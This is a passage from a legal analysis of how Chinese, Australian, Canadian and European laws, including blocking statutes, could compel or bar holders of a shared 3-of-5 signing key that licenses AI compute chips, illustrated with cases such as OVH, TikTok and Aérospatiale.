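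This opinion relies on an English translation and on principles of international law, and expressly does not interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. It can therefore show that the wording leaves room for a claim over foreign subsidiaries, but not that Chinese officials make such claims.

In practice, nationality may matter less than personal ties. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a briefing for Sweden's national China centre, says that Chinese authorities can put pressure on people abroad, including people who are not Chinese citizens, through their relatives or property in China. Carlsson thinks the law confirmed an existing practice and changed little for Chinese citizens. It did make foreign companies more aware of the practice and more suspicious of Chinese colleagues who may never have received a demand.

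### What is known of its use

No published case shows the authorities using Article 7 or Article 14 to make a company hand over a key, sign software or plant a back door. Suffolk told the MPs that neither China nor any other government had ever asked Huawei to do such a thing, according to Coda Story. Because of the secrecy duty, the lack of published cases and Suffolk's statement are both weak evidence that no such demand has been made.

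Demands on technology companies have become public in other ways. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's emails, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005, long before the National Intelligence Law existed.

More recently, in 2020, the American video-call company Zoom received requests from China about online events commemorating the Tiananmen Square killings, according to ChinaFile. Zoom closed three meetings and suspended their hosts' accounts, although two hosts were in the United States and one was in Hong Kong. It later restored the accounts and said it had been wrong to act against people outside mainland China.

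That December, American prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China who had dealt with the police and intelligence services there. They alleged he had passed on users' details and helped invent evidence of misconduct so that Zoom would end meetings. According to the prosecutors, China had blocked Zoom's service in 2019 and restored it after the company promised closer cooperation. No public evidence connects these demands to Article 7. The demands show that Chinese officials could influence an American company's decisions through its staff in China and its access to the Chinese market, without taking it to court.

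There is also no known court challenge to a demand for intelligence help. A partner at a Chinese law firm, whom Yang did not name, said that China had no such case and "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's spokesperson replied that a lack of published precedent was normal because such cases are rare. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue many government bodies, but not over acts of state in areas such as national defence and diplomacy.

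### How regulators have judged the law

Foreign regulators have generally acted without waiting for proof that China has used the law. In June 2020 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2020), barred phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. It found that Article 7 set no apparent limit on the kind of help officials could demand, and said the legal risk supported its decision even if the law could be read more benignly. The FCC also relied on Huawei's ties to the state, flaws in its equipment and classified evidence.

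The US Supreme Court gave weight to similar duties in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The judges accepted that Congress could act on the risk that ByteDance would hand over Americans' data, and did not require evidence that it had already done so.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the European Union, examined Chinese law under a stricter test, which lets European companies send personal data abroad only if its protection remains essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok stored European users' data outside China but let staff in China open it remotely. In May 2025 the Commission fined TikTok €530 million, €485 million for these transfers and €45 million for failing to explain them properly to users. It gave the company six months to comply.

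TikTok's own legal assessment had identified Chinese laws that differed materially from EU standards, including the Counter-Terrorism, Counter-Espionage, Cybersecurity and National Intelligence Laws. The Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed how those laws affected the data its staff were accessing, so the company could not guarantee equivalent protection. TikTok said it would appeal, and that it had never received a request for European users' data from the Chinese authorities, or given them any. The Commission did not find otherwise, but ruled against TikTok because the company had the burden of showing that the data was safe.

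During the inquiry, TikTok told the Commission that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it admitted that it had found a limited amount on servers there, and the Commission opened a second inquiry that July. A keyholder could make a similar mistake about a signing key, because it may not know every way its staff can reach the key. Keeping the key in Dublin gives little protection if an engineer in Beijing can use it remotely.

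### A Chinese holder among the five

None of the five keyholders in the running example is Chinese, so suppose a private research institute in Beijing replaces the Australian university. The National Intelligence Law covers the institute as an organisation, whether or not it provides communications services. "Support, assistance and cooperation" is broad enough to cover all three kinds of demand: handing over its share, signing a licence or helping to change the system. The law has no exception like the British one for keys used only for signatures.

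The institute's best argument would be that the chips' purpose has little to do with intelligence work. The connection would be weak if the chips would train a commercial chatbot, but direct if they would run a model that analyses intercepted messages. In the chatbot case, the government could turn to Articles 77 and 79 of the National Security Law of 2015, which require citizens and organisations to support the security agencies and the armed forces, and to cooperate with measures that national security work requires. The articles do not limit this help to collecting information. An order to sign or an order to refuse could fall under them, much as either could fall under a British national security notice.

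The Beijing institute could complain to the authorities under Article 27, but unlike its British counterpart, it would have no dependable way to suspend the demand or get an independent ruling on it. The other keyholders should therefore assume that the Chinese government can obtain the institute's signature, or its refusal, if it wants either badly enough. That gives the government only one of the three signatures it needs. A second Chinese keyholder would give it another, even if the two organisations seemed independent of each other.

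This would matter less under a treaty in which China openly held one key and the other parties had agreed to its vote. The danger is greater if they treat a private Chinese body as neutral when setting the threshold.

The law could also affect the original five. If the American chip maker had a subsidiary in Shanghai whose engineers could sign firmware, Chinese officials could make their demand to the subsidiary instead of the parent company. If the French foundation employed someone with family in China, officials might pressure that person without a legal order. Requiring two people to approve each signature would protect the foundation better than excluding staff by nationality, because it would also guard against bribery and pressure from other governments.

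China could also put pressure on foreign keyholders if the governed chips were on its territory. Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids interference with the normal functioning of other people's networks. Article 77 allows the authorities to freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose actions endanger China's cybersecurity and cause severe consequences. If three foreign holders refused to renew a licence and a Chinese data centre stopped, officials could try to treat the refusal as such an act. The holders could answer that the owner had accepted the licence terms when it bought the chips, but they would have to make that argument to the same authorities that had frozen their assets. A holder with no assets in China would therefore find it much easier to refuse.

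## Australia: assistance notices and powers over data centres

The Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets Australian police and intelligence agencies order almost any technology company with users in Australia to help them. Unlike British law, it forbids orders that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its security. A separate statute lets the government direct a data centre's operator during a serious incident, or send in its own specialists. Canada's Parliament is close to passing a law that allows secret orders, with a similar limit on weakening security.

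### One request and two kinds of notice

The 2018 Act added Part 15 to the Telecommunications Act 1997 and created three instruments:

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The head of ASIO (domestic security), ASIS (foreign intelligence), ASD (signals intelligence) or a police or criminal intelligence agency | The head of ASIO or of a police or criminal intelligence agency | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval |
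| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it covers | Help the company is willing to give | Help the company can already give | Help that may require a new capability |

Section 317LA of the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) also requires a state police force to get the federal police commissioner's approval before it issues an assistance notice. Australia's capability notice has the same name as the British order.

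A compulsory notice must help an agency enforce the criminal law against offences that carry at least three years in prison, or safeguard national security. Whoever issues it must consider it reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, but no judge has to approve it. An agency that needs a warrant to read someone's data must still get one.

Before issuing a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The Attorney-General must consider their report but does not have to follow it.

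### Whom the law covers and what they must do

The Act lists fifteen kinds of recipient, which it calls "designated communications providers". They include telephone companies, anyone who provides an "electronic service" with at least one user in Australia, anyone who writes software for such a service, and companies that make or supply computers or their components. An electronic service can be as simple as a website. The Act has no equivalent of the British rule that exempts operators with fewer than 10,000 users.

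The things an agency can demand include:

- removing encryption or other protection that the company applied, or that someone applied on its behalf
- providing technical information
- installing, testing or using software or equipment
- helping the agency gain access to a device, service or program
- changing a service or substituting another for it
- concealing a covert operation, though not by making false statements.

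This list is complete for compulsory notices. A capability notice cannot require a company to build a new way to remove encryption, which is much of what the British government reportedly wanted from Apple.

A company that ignores a notice faces a civil penalty of 47,619 penalty units, which was worth about A$10 million in 2018 and is worth more now because the government has raised the value of a unit. The company has a defence if complying would have required it to act in a foreign country and break that country's law. A company that complies in good faith is immune from civil lawsuits in Australia for doing so, so its fellow keyholders could not sue it there for breaking their agreement.

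Individuals face a harsher penalty for disclosure. Section 317ZF makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a provider, its employees or its contractors to reveal information about a request or notice without permission. They can consult a lawyer, and a company can publish the total number of requests and notices it has received over a period of at least six months. The ban also covers voluntary requests, so a keyholder that declines one cannot freely tell its partners about it.

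The secrecy hampers even the agencies. According to Cyber Daily, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects how agencies use the powers, found that several were asking companies for the same help, possibly because section 317ZF stopped them from telling one another.

### Would one forced signature be a systemic weakness?

Section 317ZG, in the text published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), forbids any request or notice that would make a provider build a systemic weakness or vulnerability. An agency also cannot stop a provider from repairing one. A notice has no effect to the extent that it breaks this rule.

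The Act bans systemic weaknesses, which it defines as those that affect "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company selectively introduces into technology connected with a particular person, even if nobody has identified that person. But the Act also bans a targeted weakness if it would probably jeopardise the security of information that anyone else holds, meaning that it would create a material risk of an unauthorised third party accessing that information. The ban covers new decryption capabilities and anything that makes "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective".

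The 2016 order against Apple shows how hard this line can be to draw. The program would have run on one iPhone, so the Australian government could call it a targeted weakness. Apple could reply that a tool for defeating the passcode is a new decryption capability, or that someone might steal the program and adapt it. The Justice Department argued that altering the program would invalidate its signature, which is a fairly good response to the concern about theft but doesn't address the claim about decryption.

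A signature on one chip licence is much easier for the government to defend. Nobody can reuse a licence of Petrie's kind on another chip, and the signature adds no flaw, because the chip runs its usual check and gets a valid answer. Running the chip also exposes no one else's information unless the chip holds some. A keyholder could argue that group signing is a less effective method of authentication when the members are compelled to sign. I doubt a court would accept this for one signature, but the argument would be stronger against a standing order to sign every request from a government cluster.

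The ban probably applies to handing over a key that approves licences for thousands of chips, because a copy weakens the check on all of them. It is less clear whether the ban covers handing over one share of a 3-of-5 key, since the share is useless without two more. For altered firmware, the answer depends on how the chip maker signs it. A version that skips the licence check on any chip would affect a whole class of technology, while a version tied to the serial numbers of one suspect's chips might be lawful.

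Section 317ZG therefore protects the shared system better than it protects any individual decision by a keyholder.

### A notice to the Australian university

The university in the five-keyholder example provides websites and email, so it is a designated communications provider for at least those activities. A server that delivers signed licences over the internet also appears to be an electronic service. The university can already sign, so an agency would need only an assistance notice.

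The purpose requirement is less of an obstacle here than under British or American surveillance law. The help must serve an agency's criminal enforcement or national security functions, but the Act does not require it to consist of obtaining communications. If police had a warrant to examine a cluster that needed a signed licence to run, signing one could count as helping them gain access to a device. ASIO might argue the same for chips it wanted to use to analyse its own intelligence.

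The armed forces cannot issue a notice, and the Australian Signals Directorate can only ask for voluntary help. The government would therefore need another law to compel help with training a military model. Notices are also poorly suited to ordering keyholders to withhold signatures, because the closest listed form of assistance is changing a service, which may not include shutting one down.

The university could challenge a notice in the Federal Court or the High Court, although Parliament has excluded these decisions from the simpler review available under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act. The notice would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

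### How agencies have used the powers

Agencies mostly request voluntary assistance rather than compel it. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* reports 30 uses of the powers in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23, when all were voluntary requests. InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance* reports 69 requests in 2023–24, as well as the federal police's first two compulsory assistance notices. Before then, only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory powers. iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers*, an article on the Ombudsman's findings, instead reports no compulsory notices in the latest period. The federal police figure is more reliable because it comes from the government's annual report on the powers.

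These figures exclude ASIO, whose numbers are classified. They also can't show how many companies agreed to a request because they expected a notice if they refused.

The Ombudsman's inspections suggest that agencies did not always consider requests carefully. The New South Wales police made 53 of the 69 requests in 2023–24. Their officers often adopted the applicant's reasoning and only signed and dated the form, and some forms reached them with the boxes for the legal tests already ticked (InnovationAus' *‘Sloppy’ cops flout tech surveillance laws*). The Queensland police let one request run nine months past the usual 90-day expiry. They and the federal police had also asked for help with access they already had, according to iTnews.

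In 2020, James Renwick, then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws, thought the powers necessary but proposed that a new division of the administrative tribunal, headed by a retired judge, approve compulsory notices in place of agency heads and ministers. He also wanted a clearer definition of systemic weakness, with examples of what it prohibits. The new division could have prevented a compulsory notice from being issued on the basis of a pre-ticked form, but it would not have reviewed voluntary requests, which outnumber compulsory notices.

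### Stepping into a data centre

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers the operation of computers as well as the data on them. It applies to ports, hospitals, power stations, universities and "critical data storage or processing assets". A commercial data centre usually belongs to the last group if it mainly serves a government or handles business-critical data for other critical infrastructure. A cluster that only trains a private company's model might fall outside the Act. But the minister can add an asset, and can do so privately, according to the outline in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021).

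The 2021 amendments added Part 3A, on serious cyber incidents. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), a government guide, sets out three powers. The minister can authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to demand information, direct a company to act, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to intervene.

These powers can be used only if an incident has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical asset and there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. There must be no other regulatory system that could provide a practical and effective response. Before a company can be directed to act, the minister must also find it unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. ASD can step in only if such a direction would not work.

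The minister must make the decision personally and must normally consult the company first. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, the minister also needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister before authorising ASD to intervene. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, though the minister can issue another. The department must report on the incident to Parliament's intelligence committee. The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act does not apply here either.

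Once inside, ASD can examine or alter the asset's computers, install programs, copy or delete data, and disconnect or remove machines. It cannot use force against people, and the government cannot order a company to attack someone else's computers. Disobeying a direction to act carries up to two years in prison.

Since amendments in 2024, the government can demand information and direct a company to act after non-cyber incidents too, such as a flood or a physical attack, but ASD can still step in only for a cyber incident. If keyholders refused to renew a licence and a data centre stopped, they could argue that this was not a cyber incident, because a cyber incident requires unauthorised interference and the owner had accepted terms that entitled them to refuse. That argument would help them less against information demands and directions, which no longer require a cyber incident.

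Suppose the American cloud operator runs governed chips in a Sydney data centre for a group of hospitals. ASD could enter during an attack and switch the chips off. It could not keep them running after their allowance ended, because renewal requires three signatures and controlling the building would not provide them. The government could direct the operator to sign, although the operator's signing staff may be in the United States. It could also try to direct the university, by arguing that a licence signer manages an aspect of the data centre's operation, but it would still have only two of the three signatures.

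Section 32 of the Act contains an older power that the minister can use without an incident. According to the text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, the minister may direct the operator of a critical asset "to do, or refrain from doing, a specified act or thing" where there is a risk to security. This wording would cover both an order to sign and an order to refuse. The minister must first have an adverse security assessment of the company from ASIO, negotiate in good faith, and conclude that no other regulatory system would work. Section 32 is narrower than the power to issue a British national security notice because it requires an adverse assessment, whereas a British notice can be given to a company that is not under suspicion.

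### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canada has no comparable law in force yet. The government introduced its first version in June 2025 as part of Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates objected, and in March 2026 the government put revised provisions into a separate bill, C-22, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026). The House of Commons passed C-22 on 18 June. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with amendments that the House must now consider.

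Part 2 of C-22 would apply to anyone who provides an electronic service to people in Canada or does business there. The government could impose duties on classes of "core providers" by regulation, and the public safety minister could impose the same duties on any single provider by order. The text at MyParliament.ca lists duties to build and maintain ways of extracting information, to install equipment and to keep certain metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when. The provider could comment before the minister made an order. The order would also need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, whereas Australia requires no such approval.

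Under Canada's Bill C-22, a provider could not reveal what an order says, that it exists, or even that the minister has invited comments on a draft. In June the House softened this slightly by letting the minister permit disclosure on request, and it limited orders to two years (House of Commons SECU Committee's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026)). Breaking the secrecy rule or disobeying an order could bring an administrative penalty of up to C$250,000 for an organisation and C$50,000 for an individual, and each day would count as a separate violation. These penalties could soon add up to a large sum, but breaking Australia's secrecy rule can lead to prison.

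Parliament has rewritten the protection against systemic vulnerabilities twice. The original text covered a vulnerability that created a "substantial risk" of unauthorised access to secure information. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised this text as vague. The House changed the wording to a "credible risk, based on recognized international technical standards" and excluded risks that relate only to people under a warrant or similar authority. The Senate removed the reference to standards and added the alteration of data, but kept the exclusion, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

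| | Australia | Canada, as the Senate amended the bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as systemic | A weakness in a whole class of technology | A vulnerability that creates a risk of unauthorised people reaching or altering secure information |
| Exception for targets | A weakness in one person's technology, if it does not endanger other people's information | A risk that relates only to people under a warrant or similar authority |
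| Decryption | A notice cannot require a new decryption capability | A provider need not decrypt users' data unless it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to decrypt |
| Effect | The notice has no force to that extent | The provider need not comply with that part |

The Canadian definition is better in one respect, because it is based on the danger to information, so nobody has to decide what a "class of technology" is. Canada's rule on decryption would also help a keyholder that cannot decrypt alone, but it does not expressly stop the government from ordering a redesign that would give the keyholder the missing key. To resist such an order, the keyholder would have to rely on the ban on systemic vulnerabilities.

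On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to close this gap, under which nobody could force a provider to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. One opponent, Tony Dean, argued that the amendment would erode the powers police had sought, and also that it was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. If the second claim were true, the amendment would not have taken any powers from the police. The messaging service Signal has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

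The House must also decide whether to accept a Senate amendment that would require every obligation to be necessary and proportionate. The government opposes the amendment.

Canada's C-22 would be a weak basis for forcing a chip licence, because its stated purpose is to help authorised people obtain information. If a Canadian body replaced the Australian university among the five keyholders, an order could more plausibly require it to stay able to use a decryption share than to sign a licence. The safeguard would do little to prevent a forced licence signature, since starting a chip does not by itself expose or alter anyone's secure information.

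## Blocking statutes as grounds for refusing a foreign order

Blocking statutes forbid compliance with certain foreign orders. Governments pass them to shield local companies from foreign courts and sanctions, and to get foreign authorities to ask the government for help instead of giving orders to the company. A keyholder covered by such a statute can tell a foreign court that obeying its order would be illegal at home.

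Courts consider the argument that a blocking statute prevents a company from complying with a foreign order, but they often reject it. By the end of July 2026, Canadian authorities had charged the French cloud company OVH with failing to produce customer data, although the French government had said that French law barred the company from handing the data over directly.

### The main statutes compared

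| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, law of 26 July 1968 | French nationals and residents, and staff of organisations established in France. The rule on evidence binds anyone. | Giving foreign authorities sensitive economic or technical information, or seeking or giving evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels | 6 months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for an organisation |
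| Switzerland, Criminal Code, Article 271 | Anyone acting on Swiss territory | Performing an official act for a foreign state without permission | Up to 3 years in prison, and at least 1 year in serious cases |
| EU Blocking Statute (1996) | EU residents and companies, among others | Complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex | Set by each member state (in Germany, up to €500,000) |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 48 | Organisations that handle personal data | Disclosing the data on a foreign order, unless a treaty or another GDPR rule allows it | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
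| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Cloud and similar providers | Giving foreign governments non-personal data held in the EU, if this would break EU or national law | Set by each member state |
| UK Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 | People in the UK or doing business there | Whatever a minister prohibits under the Act | Unlimited fine |
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | Organisations and individuals in China | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases |
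| China, blocking rules of 2021 | Chinese citizens and organisations | Obeying a foreign measure that the Commerce Ministry has blocked | A warning and a fine of unspecified size |

The French law, the two EU data laws and China's Data Security Law protect information, so they offer stronger grounds for refusing to hand over a key than for refusing to produce a signature, which reveals almost nothing. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could help protect a backup of a key share on a European cloud server, but not a holder who is ordered to use the share.

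The Swiss article covers only acts that normally belong to public authorities. Collecting evidence for a foreign court counts, because in Switzerland that is a judge's job. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager's chairman who had given client files to the US Justice Department. Signing a chip licence is not usually the job of a judge or official, so the article would probably not cover it.

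The EU Blocking Statute prohibits direct or indirect compliance with the sanctions in its annex (Al-Haq, *Defending Justice*, 2025), including compliance through a deliberate failure to act. The annex lists American laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the All Writs Act or the Defense Production Act, so a European keyholder could not use the statute to refuse an order under any of those three. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, wants the EU to use the statute against American sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

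The British Act also has no effect until a minister acts. If a foreign measure controls international trade and threatens British trading interests, the minister can forbid businesses in the UK to obey it. An American order to withhold licences from a British data centre might qualify. The minister can separately forbid people to give commercial documents or information to foreign authorities, for example if the demand would harm British sovereignty or security.

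### China's measures of 2026

China's Commerce Ministry made its blocking rules in 2021 but issued no order under them for five years. The first order, in May 2026, prohibited anyone in China from implementing American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

In April the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued broader regulations against "improper" foreign jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that they cover foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. A State Council department identifies such measures, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*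 (2026). The regulations also provide for injunctions against enforcement, a list of "malicious" entities and a right to civil remedies, as China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) describes.

Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns that multinational companies could face conflicting duties, because China's new tools target export controls as well as sanctions. If the US government ordered the holders of a chip licence to stop renewing it for a data centre in Shanghai, China could treat the order as an improper measure and forbid a Chinese holder to obey it. China might add a foreign holder that obeyed to its list of malicious entities.

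A second regulation, on supply chains, limits the gathering of information about Chinese suppliers. It could obstruct keyholders who want to inspect a Chinese chip owner before deciding whether to sign.

### The French law and its reporting office

Article 1 of the French law applies only to information whose disclosure to a foreign authority could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. Article 1 bis, which Parliament added in 1980, applies to economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that is meant to serve as evidence abroad, even if disclosing it would do no harm. Both articles make an exception for disclosure under international agreements. The Paris lawyers Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, who favour the law, therefore argue that "blocking statute" is a misleading name for a law that mostly directs requests into treaty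 channels.

Since 1 April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request the French blocking statute might cover must report it "without delay" to SISSE, the French economy ministry's economic security service, according to Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022). SISSE has a month to give an opinion on whether the statute applies, but its opinion does not bind a court. SISSE can also write to the foreign authority to explain the statute, according to its *La sécurité économique au quotidien*.

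Companies use the procedure. SISSE received 38 referrals in 2022, according to a document published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament. But Rouhette and colleagues note that failing to report a request currently carries no penalty.

### A person caught between two laws

American courts have dealt with this conflict for decades. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The government demanded a Swiss bank's records, but Swiss authorities formally seized them and forbade their disclosure. The company got permission to release more than 190,000 documents but not the rest, and the trial judge dismissed its case.

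The Supreme Court reinstated the case. It called fear of criminal prosecution a weighty excuse and held that dismissal was too harsh for a party that had tried in good faith to comply but could not. However, it also held that the trial judge had been entitled to order disclosure, so the party had no right to refuse, and that the judge could draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing papers.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers relied on the 1968 law in a lawsuit over a plane crash in Iowa. The Supreme Court held that a blocking statute does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence, even if producing it is a crime at home. Nor did the court have to try the treaty route first. It should instead weigh:

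- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to obtain it
- how much refusal would harm American interests, and how much compliance would harm the other country's.

Many lower courts also consider the hardship that compliance would cause and whether the company has acted in good faith.

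In a 2019 national security case, this balance worked against three Chinese banks. American investigators wanted the banks' records about a Hong Kong company that they suspected of moving money for North Korea. The banks replied that Chinese law required the United States to request the records through a treaty between the two governments. A judge held the banks in contempt and fined each one $50,000 a day, including one that had no American branch, only accounts at banks in the United States. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling. It accepted that Chinese law forbade the banks to comply directly, but gave more weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's weapons programme, and noted that China had a poor record of answering treaty requests.

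A letter from the home government helps but is not conclusive. In a 2018 case about Chinese vitamin exporters, who said that Chinese law had compelled them to fix prices, the US Supreme Court held that American judges owe a foreign government's account of its own law "respectful consideration" but are not bound by it. The exporters raised foreign compulsion as a defence to liability for past conduct, whereas a keyholder would usually be asking a court to excuse a future refusal.

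European courts face the same conflict when they enforce the EU Blocking Statute against a company that fears American sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a German telephone company had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. The bank was under American sanctions, and the company's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

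The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU blocking statute forbids compliance with the listed sanctions even if no American official has demanded it. A company may normally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can annul the termination after weighing the losses the company would suffer from keeping the contract and whether it had asked the European Commission for permission to comply.

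### Why rare prosecution weakens the defence

French courts have enforced the 1968 law only once, with a fine of €10,000, according to Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens*. The defendant was a lawyer who had tried to obtain information for a lawsuit in California. A foreign judge can therefore reasonably conclude that a French company will probably not be punished for obeying the foreign order.

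The OVH case was largely about whether a blocking statute can justify refusing a foreign order. In April 2024, Canadian police conducting a national security investigation obtained an order for account details linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVH's French parent company argued that it had no physical presence in Canada and could not lawfully comply. SISSE supported it in two letters. In an affidavit quoted in heise's *Canadian Court*, a company lawyer said that staff could go to prison in France for obeying the order, while the company could be in contempt of court in Ontario for refusing.

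In September 2025 the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order. The judge accepted that the French law applied but found no "real risk" of prosecution. The judge also held that OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada through its business there, and that police did not have to use the treaty between Canada and France. OVH still did not produce the data. OVHcloud (2026) says that it will contest the resulting charges, which include obstruction of justice, and that French authorities had offered to process a treaty request within weeks.

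In *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), a Canadian lawyer objects that the duty to obey a statute does not depend on how often prosecutors use it. The lawyer also warns that other countries could order Canadian companies to break Canadian law, and Canada would have no principled reason to complain.

The Ontario judge's reasoning about the risk of prosecution is more convincing on hardship to OVH than on respect for France. That risk is relevant to how much OVH would suffer by complying, but it is poor evidence of how much the rule matters to France, which had written twice to defend its law and had offered a quick alternative.

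Rouhette and colleagues add that French criminal investigations are secret, so there may be recent cases that the public doesn't know about. That is possible, but a company cannot prove a risk by pointing to investigations it doesn't know about. They also cite courts that have taken the law more seriously. In March 2024 a California court followed SISSE's opinion in a dispute between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and required the parties to use an international convention on evidence. A Scottish court also used the convention in 2025. But the English High Court refused to give effect to the French law in June 2024, for much the same reason as the Ontario court.

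A bill before the French parliament, introduced in March 2026, would raise the penalties. *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l’économie française* (Plassard, 2026) proposes fines of up to €5 million or 10% of turnover for companies, and up to five years in prison for individuals. It would also punish failure to report a request to SISSE with up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. By June the prime minister had asked Plassard and two other deputies to recommend wider changes to economic security policy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 73* (2026).

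Higher maximum fines might persuade some foreign judges, but the Ontario judge was looking for actual prosecutions, which would require France to punish companies that foreign courts have already threatened. The French government decided against higher penalties in 2022, reportedly because it doubted they would persuade certain foreign authorities.

### An American order to the French foundation

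In the five-keyholder example, suppose an American court orders the French foundation to sign licences for a cluster in Virginia and forbids it to tell anyone. The two American holders have already signed, so the foundation's signature would be the third and last one needed.

If the foundation has no staff, money or other presence in the United States, it can probably ignore the order, since a French court would be unlikely to enforce it. But if it keeps its endowment at a bank in New York, or its director often travels to the United States, the American court can punish it, so the foundation needs a legal excuse for refusing.

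French law binds the foundation because its seat is in France, and it binds the foundation's staff even when they are abroad. The foundation must tell SISSE about any request the law covers, but the American gag forbids this. At present the foundation risks a penalty only for breaking the gag, which gives it a strong incentive to stay silent. Plassard's bill would also penalize it for failing to notify SISSE. The foundation's best first step would be to ask the American court, through a lawyer, for permission to notify SISSE. French law does not require the foundation to warn the other four keyholders, and would not protect it if it did.

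Whether the French law covers the request depends on what the Americans want:

| American demand | Article 1 (harm to French interests) | Article 1 bis (evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key share | Possibly, if the share could be used against French interests | Probably, if investigators need it to read evidence |
| Say who has received licences | Possibly, if the answer is sensitive enough | Yes, if the answer is for use in proceedings |
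| Sign a licence | Doubtful | Perhaps, if running the chips would produce evidence |
| Refuse to sign | No | No |

The foundation could argue that a signature is technical information, which the law forbids it to communicate "in any form". The *Guide à usage des entreprises d’identification des données sensibles* (2022), by SISSE and the French business associations AFEP and MEDEF, gives algorithms, software and parameters as examples of technical data. A signature is also data that only the keyholders can produce.

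The counterargument is that these examples are valuable for what they reveal, while a signature on a random number reveals nothing about the foundation or its key. Article 1 also covers only communication to foreign public authorities, so it may not apply if the foundation sends a court-ordered signature to a private company that owns the chips. Under the guide, information is covered only if disclosing it would cause major harm and the organisation or its work is "strategic", so a small foundation might not qualify. The guide does not bind the courts or SISSE, however.

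If the law does not cover signatures, the American court has no conflict to weigh. If it does, several of the *Aérospatiale* factors still favour the Americans, because the demand is specific and the chips will not run without the third signature. The foundation's better arguments are that its key share has always been in France and that the Australian or British holder could sign instead.

The foundation also cannot make OVH's argument that a treaty offers another way to get the same thing. Treaties on legal assistance help states collect evidence. If the United States instead wants the chips to run, the treaty may provide no procedure for requesting that, and France may have no power under its own law to make the foundation sign.

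SISSE's timetable is also too slow for chip licences. If licences last a week, about four renewals will come due during a month's wait for an opinion. The foundation can refuse to sign while it waits and let the chips stop, but the American court may be fining it every day. If the court instead ordered it to withhold a signature, the foundation could comply by doing nothing, and the French law would give it no reason to resist.

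### A blocking statute for keyholders

A law designed to protect keyholders from foreign orders would have to cover using a key, as well as disclosing it or information about it. It could forbid a holder from signing, refusing to sign, or changing the system on a foreign state's orders, regardless of who receives the result. The ban would also have to cover orders that arrive through a parent company or a contract.

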